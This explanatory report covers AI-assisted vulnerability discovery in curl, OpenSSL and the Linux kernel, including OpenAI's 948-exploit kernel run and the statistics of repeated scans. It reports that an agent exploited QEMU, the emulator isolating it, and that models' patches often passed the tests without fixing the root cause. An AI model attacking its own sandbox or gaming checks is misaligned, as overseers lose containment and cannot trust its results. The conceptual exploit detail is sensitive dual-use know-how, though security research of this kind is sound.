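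Nine of the 12 flaws involve an out-of-bounds write or a bad pointer, which fuzzers can in principle detect. Two others produce wrong results without a crash. With certain signature methods, OpenSSL's command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file and reported success. A low-level encryption function could leave up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted.

The 12 flaws also include three low-severity ones that come from the same mistake, in which OpenSSL reads a value without first checking its type. AISLE reported one of these in December and the other two in January, so the first may have led to the others.

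### Comparing the two libraries

The counts of one vulnerability in curl and 12 in OpenSSL probably don't mean that curl's code was much better, because curl later fixed 51 vulnerabilities in its three releases from June to October. In both libraries, many of the flaws were in code that few people use. Four of OpenSSL's 12 concern PKCS#12, a format for storing private keys that programs seldom accept from untrusted sources. The high-severity curl bug is an exception because it involves HTTP/2, which curl uses by default for HTTPS addresses when the server supports it.

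The amount of searching explains more of the difference. The curl result came from a single Mythos scan, while AISLE reported its 12 OpenSSL flaws over about four months. AISLE then found far more flaws in curl than the Mythos scan had, but its engineers worked on curl for about a year.

The scanning system also seems to matter. AISLE found bugs in August within days of the other tools finding none, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable releases, said he was seeing the same pattern in Linux. Yet Anthropic's OSS Scanner found the worst curl bug after AISLE had been examining the library for months. Nobody has published a test of these systems on the same version of curl with the same budget, so it is impossible to say how much of AISLE's lead came from its software and how much from its staff's time.

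The last difference is what each project counts as a vulnerability. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating one medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the team's initial verdicts, which look very different from those of the bounty years:

| Reports to curl | Total | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
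| Bounty, April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 (one still undecided) | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) | 311 (65%) |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

Of OSS Scanner's reports, 91% identified real bugs but only 11% identified real vulnerabilities, all five of them low in severity. Following one of the four mistaken reports would have replaced correct code with code containing the flaw the report warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were high in quality but labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities, and he said curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

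The 91% is close to the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard, which may also measure the share of reported bugs that are real rather than the share that the software's developers would call vulnerabilities.

curl had also recently raised its standard. It now treats the most far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, so some of the 36 might have received CVEs a few months earlier. Under the system that Stenberg (2026) described in *Scrutinize our assessments*, anyone can read these decisions on GitHub and argue against them.

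OpenSSL seems to have assigned CVEs more freely in January. One of its 12 CVEs covers an out-of-bounds write in a component that buffers text line by line. Mraz wrote that an attacker was unlikely to control the conditions that trigger it, and curl's team might now classify such a problem as an ordinary bug. A stricter standard could have excluded several of OpenSSL's ten low-severity CVEs, but it would still have included the oversized IV, which OpenSSL rated high severity because an attacker could trigger it without a key.

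## Linux kernel flaws that stayed hidden for years

In 2026, researchers using AI found several flaws in the Linux kernel that were both old and serious, unlike the worst flaws in curl and OpenSSL. Two of them, Copy Fail and GhostLock, let any logged-in user take full control of a machine. Another, in the kernel's network file server, was more than 20 years old and let an outsider overwrite kernel memory without logging in. The syzbot fuzzing service seems to have missed these bugs for different reasons.

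### Copy Fail and the four extra bytes

The kernel has its own encryption code, which ordinary programs can use through the AF_ALG interface. A program can pass this code part of a file to decrypt using the splice system call, which avoids copying the data. The encryption code then works directly on the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of the file. Every program that reads the file shares that copy.

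Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) involves a decryption routine called authencesn, which developers wrote for IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypting network traffic. IPsec numbers its packets, and authencesn has to rearrange the two halves of each number before it can check a packet for tampering. It used the caller's output buffer as scratch space and wrote four bytes past the area meant for its output. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, the finders' own account, traces the flaw to changes that were each reasonable when developers made them:

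| Year | Change | Effect of the scratch writes |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The kernel gains authencesn | Harmless, because only the kernel's own IPsec code uses the routine |
| 2015 | AF_ALG opens such routines to ordinary programs, and authencesn starts writing past its output | The extra bytes land in the program's own buffer |
| 2017 | AF_ALG starts using the same memory for input and output | The extra bytes can land in the page cache |

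The 2017 change was an optimisation. During decryption, the kernel copied most of the message into the output buffer but attached the last part, an authentication tag, by reference. If the tag came from a file, the end of the output was the file's cached copy, and authencesn wrote its extra bytes there. A user with permission only to read a file, even a program that runs with administrator rights, could therefore change what every other program read from it.

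Anyone reviewing just one of these changes would have had little reason to suspect a problem. AF_ALG relied on every decryption routine to stay within its own output, but nothing enforced or documented that rule.

Kernel developers merged a fix on 1 April 2026, four weeks before the public announcement. The fix restores separate memory for input and output. According to the commit message, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-31431*, sharing the memory had brought no benefit. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since listed Copy Fail among the flaws that attackers are known to have used.

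### A write that breaks no memory rule

KASAN, the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer, tracks which memory is in use and reports accesses outside it. Copy Fail's four-byte write fell inside the page cache, which is valid memory that the kernel itself had added to the output, so there was no invalid access to report. KASAN does not track which users may change which files.

The flaw leaves few other signs. The decryption fails because the data isn't a genuine message, so the program receives an ordinary error. The kernel doesn't mark the cached copy as changed, so it never writes the four bytes to disk, and checking the file on disk reveals no change.

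The bug also needs no special timing. A fuzzer could have triggered it many times and recorded only failed decryptions, although Im gives no evidence that one did. To detect it, the fuzzer would have needed an extra test, such as comparing the cached file before and after each run.

### The hint behind a one-hour scan

Theori found Copy Fail with Xint Code, its AI scanning tool, after one of its researchers, Taeyang Lee, had worked out where to look. Lee had studied AF_ALG for kernelCTF, Google's bounty programme for kernel exploits. He realised that splice could bring cached files into the encryption code, and suspected that this was a neglected source of bugs.

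The scan's prompt directed Xint Code to the kernel's encryption directory, with instructions to examine all the code that system calls could reach. It also included Lee's observation that splice could deliver the cached pages of read-only files. After about an hour, the tool listed Copy Fail as its most severe finding.

The tool still had to find that authencesn wrote past its output and that the extra bytes could reach the page cache. But Lee had supplied much of the idea, and the hour does not include his earlier research. The only account of the scan comes from Theori, which sells Xint Code. The kernel commit confirms that the bug was real but does not show how it was found. Im says the scan found other severe bugs but does not say how many of its reports were wrong.

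### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

On 7 May, eight days after Theori announced Copy Fail, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of related flaws in the kernel's network code. One was in IPsec and the other in the RxRPC protocol. In both cases, the kernel decrypted incoming data in place, even when the memory holding it belonged to the page cache. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the flaws became public before they had a CVE.

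Kim's *Dirty Frag* puts the flaws it describes in the same class as Copy Fail and Dirty Pipe. Dirty Pipe is a Linux flaw from 2022, so researchers knew about this kind of bug before Xint Code found one. Kim's summary lists Kim as the discoverer and mentions no AI tool, so there is no good reason to count Dirty Frag as an AI find.

Another flaw, Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), followed within a week. William Bowling disclosed it on 13 May, along with a patch. The kernel marks network buffers whose memory is shared so that it does not decrypt data on top of a cached file. *Fragment Amnesia*, by the security company Antiy, explains that the kernel lost this mark when it merged two buffers and could then treat a cached file as private memory. Antiy traces the flaw directly to the Dirty Frag patch, while Bowling's team called it a separate bug in the same part of the kernel. Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)*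 points out that the Dirty Frag patches did not fix it.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to Fragnesia. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (James, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the original announcement, which credited Bowling and the V12 security team. By 16 May, V12's *Fragnesia* (2026) credited Bowling with finding the flaw "with V12", which suggests that V12 is also the name of a tool, but the credit does not explain what the tool did. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) instead credits Claude Mythos and OpenAI Daybreak. That summary is poor evidence because it is labelled "AI generated" and conflicts with the finders' account.

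### GhostLock and the wrong task

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is in the code for futexes, locks that let the tasks in a program take turns. If an urgent task is waiting for a lock that a less urgent one holds, the kernel can raise the holder's priority so that it finishes sooner. The kernel keeps a record of the wait on the waiting task's stack, and the task has a pointer to that record. When the wait ends, the function `remove_waiter` clears the pointer.

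`remove_waiter` cleared the pointer of whichever task was running, because a task normally does its own cleanup. But a running task can also move a sleeping task from one lock's queue to another's. If the kernel detected that the move would cause a deadlock, it undid the move, and `remove_waiter` then cleared the running task's pointer instead of the sleeping task's. The sleeping task later woke up and reused the part of its stack that its pointer still referred to, which made the bug a use-after-free.

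ITPro reports that Nebula Security, which announced the flaw, attributed it to a function reused by a caller it was never written for. The fix by Dong (2026), in *rtmutex*, makes the function act on the task named in the record and adds a comment warning that this may not be the running task. The faulty code dates from 2011, and the fix reached the kernel in April 2026.

Nebula says its AI tool VEGA found GhostLock, but this statement is the only direct evidence of the tool's role. The commit credits four people and mentions no tool. One of the four, Yuan Tan, had written to kernel developers to ask how to deliver VEGA's results. In that message, Tan says the team prioritized bugs that ordinary users could trigger and had worked with student volunteers on fixes for more than 100 bugs. The message does not describe how VEGA searches or how closely people direct it.

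Nebula is also the source for two figures in The Hacker News, a 97% success rate for its exploit and a $92,337 reward from Google. Independent evidence for the bug itself comes from an administrator at the University of Hamburg, who reported on a mailing list hosted by Openwall that Nebula's test program crashed an Ubuntu system. Two other systems were not vulnerable.

Fuzzers had probably come close to triggering GhostLock. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53163 kernel* (2026) describes a crash that syzbot triggered in `remove_waiter` after Dong's fix, using the same kind of futex operation. The kernel had detected the deadlock before it filled in the record, so the record contained no task. The old code had not crashed in this situation, but the new code did because it used the missing task. GhostLock requires a record that the kernel has filled in, so syzbot had not necessarily triggered it, but the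 crash shows that the fuzzer could reach the same function by the same route.

Even if syzbot had triggered GhostLock, KASAN might not have reported it. According to *Linux* (Vega Agent, 2026), a message from Nebula's account, KASAN cannot detect this kind of use-after-free on the stack. KASAN's developers removed a check on the lifetime of stack objects in 2019 because it was hard to implement and had limited value. The removal helps explain why fuzzing missed the bug in recent years, but the bug had already been in the kernel for eight years by then.

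### A buffer sized for a different reply

KASAN can detect the network file system (NFS) bug. NVD's *CVE-2026-31402 Detail* describes it as a heap overflow, which is an out-of-bounds write in memory allocated while the program runs. NFS lets computers share files over a network, as does SMB, the protocol that ksmbd implements. Linux's NFS server runs inside the kernel. In NFS version 4.0, the server saves its last reply to certain requests so that it can resend the reply if the client repeats the request.

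The server saved these replies in a 112-byte buffer. A comment in the code showed that the developers had calculated this size by adding up the parts of a reply to a file-open request. The calculation was correct, but developers later added file locking and did not enlarge the buffer. When a client requests a lock that conflicts with an existing one, the server's refusal includes the name of the existing lock's owner, which can be 1,024 bytes long. The server copied the whole reply into the buffer without checking that it fit. According to Layton (2026) in *nfsd*, the server could write 944 bytes past the end of the buffer.

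Layton, the maintainer who wrote the patch, added a length check and had the server save only the status of any reply that was too long. This stopped the overflow but introduced a smaller bug: a client that repeated a refused request got a malformed reply. A later patch, which openEuler copied into its own kernel, allocates a larger buffer when necessary.

*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) dates the bug to March 2003, but the change it quotes as proof is from September of that year. That change created the buffer, which was large enough at the time. The bug appeared when developers added locking, sometime before the kernel moved to the version-control system git in 2005, so it was about 21 or 22 years old when Anthropic reported it in February 2026.

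Nicholas Carlini, lead author of Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview, found the flaw using Claude Code and the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Lynch, he used a simple script that gave the agent a prompt for each of the kernel's source files in turn. The prompt said that the agent was in a hacking contest and hinted that it should look for a vulnerability in that file. This was much less guidance than Theori gave Xint Code, since the prompt did not mention NFS, locking or any suspected weakness.

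Carlini still had to check the results. In his report, published as Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M3T0RBQ8 · torvalds/linux*, he said he had confirmed the bug and written the text himself. He had several hundred other kernel crashes he hadn't had time to check. Two older Claude models he tried found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found. Layton's patch confirms the bug, but the account of the search comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Lynch found five kernel bugs that Carlini had reported or fixed, including another in the code that moves tasks between futex queues.

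KASAN reported the overflow when Carlini triggered it, so fuzzers had probably never triggered it themselves. They would have needed a running NFS server, two clients that each completed several exchanges with it, and a lock owner's name longer than about 80 bytes, which the protocol allows but programs seldom use. Coverage would have been little help in finding such a name, as with the SQLite and FFmpeg bugs. People reading the code may have found the careful calculation in the comment reassuring.

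### The protection that had gone missing

Like the ksmbd bug that o3 found, a flaw in net/sched, the kernel's packet scheduler, depended on two threads acting at nearly the same moment. The scheduler decides when to send network packets and can apply an action, such as dropping, to packets that match a rule. Several rules can share an action, which the kernel looks up by number.

The lookup relies on read-copy-update (RCU), which lets threads read shared data without waiting for a lock. A thread that deletes an object must wait for threads already reading it to finish before freeing the memory. In net/sched, the deleting thread freed the action immediately, so another thread could find the action just before it was freed and keep using it afterwards.

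Jamal Hadi Salim's fix for CVE-2026-53264 restored the missing wait. In the patch, which Tammela (2026) reviewed in *net/sched*, Salim explained that the kernel had this protection in about 2017, but a developer wrongly removed it. A comment justified the removal with the false claim that actions were always attached to rules. Fuzzing helped with the repair, because syzbot's patch-testing service found an error in Salim's first version.

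STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) puts the bug's age at only two or three years. Both dates could be right if a later change to the lookup made the missing protection matter.

Lee Jia Jie found the bug during an internship at STAR Labs, a security firm in Singapore. It was his first work on the Linux kernel. He used AI to find the bug, write a test that crashed the kernel and make the race happen more often. He wrote that the AI had found the bug "without much extra context" but had clear blind spots, and that he still had to use his own judgement. He did not name the model.

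Kyle Zeng, whom the patch credits, had already reported the bug. The copy of the patch in openEuler's *net* gives Zeng's email address as kylebot at OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* mistakenly describes KyleBot as an AI system. The patch does not mention whether Zeng used an AI system.

Fuzzers probably missed this bug because of its timing. Jia Jie's program was designed to provoke the race, and an early version still needed more than 15 minutes to succeed. He also had to get other data to replace the action within the same brief gap, which a fuzzer would not have needed because KASAN could have reported the stray access without it. But a fuzzer would first have had to generate the right two operations and run them together.

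Jia Jie later looked for other places where the kernel freed memory immediately even though readers relied on RCU, and found another exploitable bug in its performance-monitoring code. Models can also miss races in code they have examined closely. *Bad Epoll* describes a race Chung found in the kernel's epoll code, which Mythos had missed even though it found a different race there.

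## OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel

Researchers announced Copy Fail and GhostLock one at a time and explained each in detail, whereas OpenAI found 948 flaws in a single run of an automated system on the current kernel source in mid-October 2026. Each flaw came with a working exploit that gave an ordinary user the powers of root, the Linux administrator account. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, the run cost $1.2 million and also produced a draft patch for every flaw.

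News reports disagree about which model OpenAI used. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), quoting Axios, names GPT-6 Cyber, while OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber is more likely. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, called the model unreleased, but OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) had already announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber the day after it published the Linux results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra for authorised security testing. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity and at first gave access only to selected customers.

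### From 2,308 candidates to 948 exploits

The kernel has about 40 million lines of source code, so OpenAI first used agents it calls scouts to choose where to search. *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026), the fullest account of the numbers, reports that the scouts selected 5,034 areas totaling 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. The areas averaged about 560 lines, far fewer than the 3,300 that Heelan selected himself and gave to o3.

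Other agents, called analysts, searched the selected code for flaws and listed 2,308 candidates in 12 hours. Agents then tried to trigger each candidate by writing test programs and running them in isolated virtual machines with tools that detect memory errors. They reproduced 1,724 of the candidates.

Next, agents tried to turn the reproduced flaws into attacks. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access and 291 that leaked information the user was not allowed to read. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws that led to root access. Agents drafted the patches, and people reviewed the results before sending them to kernel developers.

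| Result | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | 100% |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 75% |
| Root exploits, including repeats | 1,169 | 51% |
| Distinct flaws with a root exploit | 948 | 41% |

The other 25% of candidates may still include real flaws. Antipov explains that the system lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm them. Some may have needed hardware that a virtual machine does not have, which is also a problem for fuzzers. The detection tools could also have missed a flaw like Copy Fail, which broke no memory rule, even if an analyst had described it correctly.

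The count fell from 1,169 to 948 because 221 working exploits repeated flaws that OpenAI had already counted. If repeats were equally common among all 1,724 reproduced candidates, there would be about 1,400 distinct flaws. Any such count also depends on whether the same mistake in several places is treated as one flaw or, as in OpenSSL's January list, several.

Accounts also differ on how long the run took. Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, says finding and confirming all 948 flaws took about 30 hours. Antipov says reproducing the 1,724 took 30 hours and the whole study took ten days. Antipov's version is more plausible, since writing more than a thousand exploits came afterwards. It is unclear whether the 30 hours include the 12 hours the analysts spent searching.

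In 42 hours, the system reproduced more kernel bugs than syzbot's usual yearly total of about 1,500. The comparison is unfair to syzbot, though, because it has already reported most of the bugs it can easily reach, so its yearly total mainly reflects bugs that have newly come within its reach. Some of the flaws OpenAI found may also have already been in syzbot's large backlog of unfixed bugs, but OpenAI's published totals don't separate these from new discoveries.

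### What a working exploit proves

An exploit is much stronger evidence than a written report or even a crash. To get root, a program has to reach the faulty code with an ordinary user's rights and control the resulting error well enough to change something important. Every exploit started from an ordinary account, so Tso's complaint about automatically found bugs that only an administrator can trigger does not apply to these 948.

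The exploits also had to get past the kernel's usual protections. OpenNET lists four that were active in the tests, which used typical Linux distributions:

- SMEP stops the kernel from running code that sits in an ordinary program's memory.
- SMAP stops the kernel from reading or writing that memory except where it means to.
- KASLR loads the kernel at a random address, so an attacker does not know where anything is.
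- Hardened usercopy checks the size of data that the kernel copies to or from a program.

However, a program can get root without using the flaw it was meant to test. In one of OpenAI's early runs, 20 of 200 successful exploits used a different flaw. Antipov reports that OpenAI tightened the procedure after noticing this but does not give the later error rate. If it had stayed at 10%, roughly 95 of the 948 would have been credited to the wrong flaw.

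In a more unusual case, an agent's attempts to exploit a suspected flaw in the kernel's system call code kept ending in a crash. The agent traced the fault to QEMU, the emulator that ran the virtual machines, and said so in its report. At the next stage, an agent wrote an exploit for QEMU. OpenNET does not say whether this exploit could break out of the virtual machine or only gave the agent more privileges inside it. Either way, the agents had attacked part of the system meant to isolate them, and success would have revealed nothing about Linux on a physical machine.

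Whether an exploit works also depends on the target's configuration. Much of the kernel consists of optional modules, such as drivers and network protocols, and distributions differ in which ones they include and whether an ordinary user's request can load them. An exploit for a flaw in one module is useless on a machine without that module. The exploits also required local access, so an attacker would first need an account or another way to run a program on the machine.

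Google's kernelCTF, which uses a hardened kernel with fewer features that an attacker can reach, gives some idea of how much the configuration matters. According to OpenNET, 21 of OpenAI's root exploits and 25 of its information leaks worked there. OpenAI's exploits therefore gained root on the hardened system through only about 2% of the 948 flaws. Other flaws might also give root there if someone adapted the exploits to that system.

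But 21 is a large number by kernelCTF's standards. In all of 2026, the programme's participants had demonstrated 26 root exploits, and one run almost matched that total on a system that Google set up to be difficult to exploit. The two figures also suggest that turning off unneeded features protects a machine from most of these flaws, including ones nobody has found yet. OpenAI recommended stronger isolation between processes and faster patching.

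The agents used at least ten exploitation techniques that OpenAI considered new. Some arranged objects in kernel memory, and others changed data to give an ordinary user more privileges. Attackers may be able to reuse a technique with another flaw after the original bug is fixed.

### What the $1,280 leaves out

The total cost was $1,213,430 in OpenAI API credits. That is about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws, including spending on candidates that came to nothing, or about $700 for each of the 1,724 reproduced candidates. For someone concerned only with systems as well protected as kernelCTF, the cost is about $58,000 for each of the 21 root exploits.

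API credits measure what a customer would pay, which may be more or less than the run cost OpenAI. They also don't cover the engineers who built the system or the people who checked its results. Even at one hour per flaw, checking 948 flaws would take a specialist about 24 working weeks. Kernel developers then have to review every patch again, at their own or their employers' expense.

OpenAI compared its costs with prizes at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, where a similar exploit has earned about $20,000 to $70,000. At those rates, the 948 exploits would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million, though Antipov points out that nobody sold them or paid these sums. The totals also assume a constant price per exploit, but contests pay for a few exploits at a time, and a buyer with hundreds of ways to get root has little reason to pay full price for another. The comparison is more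 useful as a measure of labour, because it suggests that work that organisers had to offer tens of thousands of dollars for now costs a small fraction of that.

Monitor's *OpenAI odkril približno tisoč varnostnih ranljivosti v Linuxovem jedru* links this change to the gradual disappearance of bug bounties, because open-source projects don't have millions to spend on rewards.

### An older model in July

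OpenAI had tried an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the kernel in July. Fikar reports in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that the new model found about five times as many root flaws as Sol, which implies that Sol found around 190. Developers had been patching the kernel between the two scans, so the new model had fewer of the old bugs left to find. OpenAI concluded from the comparison that stronger models find more vulnerabilities.

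This is better evidence than most comparisons between models on real software, because both models searched for unknown bugs in the same program. But the fivefold difference in results may not reflect an equal difference in ability. Fikar does not mention how much OpenAI spent on the July run, whether it used the same scouts and analysts, or how much of the kernel it covered.

It would also help to know how many of July's flaws appeared again in October. If developers had not yet fixed them, the new model could have found them again, plus about 760 more. If it missed many of them, each run finds only some of the flaws, and another run with the older model might still be worthwhile.

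### The draft patches

A patch can block one way to trigger a flaw and leave another open, as Heelan's first ksmbd patch did. A system that tests a patch only by rerunning the original exploit would not detect this, because the patch passes if that exploit fails.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at 1Password, found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that models often make this mistake. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail. The researchers varied the instructions and the way the models worked, from giving a single answer to exploring the code freely. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

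Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that, for now, highly automated patching was more likely to cause new problems or hide old ones than to fix a known vulnerability.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic for OpenAI's run. The study used six vulnerabilities chosen for their difficulty, while many kernel bugs can be fixed by adding a length check or a lock. OpenAI's model was also newer. But the study shows why the number of draft patches is a poor measure of the number of fixes, and why OpenAI left the final decision to people. Antipov reports that specialists checked the cause of each flaw, the exploit and the proposed change before sending anything to kernel developers.

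### Fixes and the 299 flaws under discussion

OpenAI sent hundreds of reports and patches to the kernel's maintainers, starting with the most serious flaws. By the end of the ten-day study, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the main kernel and another 43 had patches ready. People were discussing 299 in public. The headline *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is too optimistic, because OpenAI had drafted nearly 1,000 patches but only 6% of the flaws had a fix in the main kernel.

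Fadilpašić also highlighted the 299, writing that a third of the flaws had been publicly discussed. Most of these were probably OpenAI's own reports rather than flaws other researchers had already found, though the published figures do not settle the matter. Antipov lists them straight after the fixed flaws and those with patches, as part of the maintainers' progress. Kernel developers normally review patches on public mailing lists, so OpenAI's reports would have led to public discussion as soon as work on the fixes began.

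Others may well have found some of the flaws independently. Two researchers had already reported the same packet scheduler bug, and by autumn several companies were scanning the kernel with AI. The number of independent discoveries indicates how easily an attacker could find the same flaws. Counting them would require comparing the date of each public report with the date OpenAI's system found the flaw.

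It is also unclear whether the 299 include the 61 and the 43. Even if they don't, at least 545 flaws had no fix, finished patch or public discussion when the study ended. OpenAI announced the total less than three weeks after the run, while most of the flaws were still open. The announcement did not reveal where they were, but attackers could learn from it that a search of the kernel was likely to find flaws. Amprazis raised concerns about what will happen when people who would misuse comparable models get access to them.

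Most users don't get a fix from the main kernel until their distribution copies it into an older version. A few hundred privilege escalation fixes arriving together would add a lot to that work.

### Doubts and hopes

Some readers did not believe the numbers. A Slashdot commenter called the evidence "#TrustMeBro", and one on OpenNET asked how many of the exploits the AI had hallucinated. Another OpenNET reader pointed to the count of working exploits in reply, which led to the question of who had checked that they worked. Apart from the kernel developers who handled the reports, outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI for that verification.

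The 61 fixes are the best independent evidence, since developers had to agree that there was something to fix. They support the claim that the system found many real bugs, but are weaker evidence that all 948 lead to root, because a kernel developer will usually fix a memory error without first confirming that anyone can exploit it. If OpenAI submitted the exploits to Google's kernelCTF programme, the results could provide a better test, because the programme requires a working demonstration.

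Monitor was more hopeful, arguing that if the number of holes is finite, developers will soon have closed them all. OpenAI's run is poor evidence for that. The scouts left out 93% of the kernel, and although they presumably chose the most promising 7%, nobody knows how many flaws the rest contains. The fivefold increase since July also suggests that the model's ability to find flaws limited the number found more than the number left in the code did.

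## How often repeated runs find a bug

OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws came from a single run, and the published figures don't show how many of them a second run would find. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same model and prompt often end differently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for security testing, explains that these differences are hard to remove because a run involves many random choices, and two runs follow the same path only if every choice matches. If each of 500 choices had a 99% chance of matching, the whole path would match less than 1% of the time.

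Variation between runs makes any single result less reliable, but a model that usually misses a bug may still find it on a later attempt.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each run independently has probability *p* of finding a particular bug. Then *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

OpenAI's o3 found the Kerberos bug in ksmbd in 8% of runs. At that rate, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it at least once.

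| Hit rate per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 90% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9 | 28 | 56 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

If each run has a small chance *p* of finding a bug (the hit rate), a 90% chance of finding it at least once takes about 2.3/*p* runs. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost just under $20 a run. At that price, a 90% chance of finding one bug would cost about $560 if the hit rate were 8% and $46,000 if it were 0.1%. In a real search, nobody knows the hit rate in advance, or whether there is a bug to find.

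### How much 100 runs reveal

A hundred runs give only a rough estimate of the hit rate. For o3's 8 successes in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.5% to 15%, calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of experiments. The number of runs needed for a 90% chance of finding the bug could therefore be from about 15 to 65.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the same bug in 3 of 100 runs, which gives an interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. The two intervals overlap, and the counts are only weak evidence that the models differ. If both models had the same true hit rate, their 11 successes would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 21% of the time. Heelan's estimate that o3 was two to three times better may be right, but his data are also compatible with no difference.

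The comparison with Sonnet 3.5, which never found the bug, is stronger. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 8 to 0 less than 1% of the time. A model with a true hit rate of 3% would still miss the bug in all 100 runs in about 1 experiment out of 21.

### Averages and blind spots

Separate runs with the same model and prompt do not influence one another, so the formula works for a single bug whose hit rate is known. It gives wrong answers when someone uses the average hit rate across many bugs as the rate for each. Suppose a model finds 8% of a program's bugs in one run. After 28 runs, it will have found about 90% of them if every bug has an 8% hit rate, but still only 8% if it always finds the same bugs and can never find the rest.

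Tests on real bugs fall between these extremes. *CyberGym* (2025) gave agents descriptions of 1,507 real vulnerabilities and asked for inputs that would trigger them. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) withheld the descriptions. An agent had to find a vulnerability in a project from OSS-Fuzz, write an input that crashed the program and produce a working patch. It got credit for any vulnerability, not only the one the researchers had in mind.

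Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.1% of these tasks on its first attempt. The researchers then had it retry the failures, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, which raised the total to 41.2%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a second attempt would have raised the total to 57% even without that help. The researchers report that without it, tasks that failed once "overwhelmingly fail again", but they give no figure.

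Switching models helps somewhat, but models tend to miss the same bugs. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) gave three Claude models 77 challenges, each built from a known bug in one of 43 open-source projects, and asked them to cause crashes. The models succeeded on 60, 50 and 35 of the challenges. If their failures had been unrelated, there would have been about three challenges that no model solved, but there were 13.

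Models from different companies show a similar overlap. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) covers 344 real bugs in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The agents were told which source files to search and what type of bug to look for. On the 104 Firefox bugs, GPT-5.5 solved 46 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29. Both solved 20 of the same bugs, compared with the 13 expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine Firefox bugs that GPT-5.5 did not, but only two such bugs in Chrome's engine.

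The OpenBSD search does not imply a hit rate of 1 in 1,000 for the SACK bug, because runs aimed at different files are not repeats of the same trial. If only one of Carlini and colleagues' agents had the right file, the result is one success in one attempt, which is compatible with any true rate above about 2.5%. Their benchmark of OSS-Fuzz projects made one attempt at each entry point, so it doesn't show how many more crashes a second attempt would produce.

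### Similar totals, different bugs

The most detailed study of repetition is *The History Is the Detector* (2026), by Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM. They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with identical settings. Their system turns past security fixes into rules and uses ordinary software to find places in a program where those rules might apply. A small model, GPT-5 mini, then judges each of these candidates. The model received the same 8,115 candidates in all ten scans, so the differences in their results arose after that point.

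Each of the ten scans reported 125 to 147 suspected bugs. Together they reported 243 different locations, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. The model was much more likely to report some locations than others. A typical scan reported about 55% of the 243, and if every location had had that same chance in each scan, fewer than one would be expected to appear in all ten and about one to appear exactly once.

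On average, three scans found 76% of the 243 suspected bug locations, and five found 86%. The researchers estimated that endless repetition would find about 302. Nobody had confirmed the suspected bugs by running the program, so some of the extra locations may be false positives.

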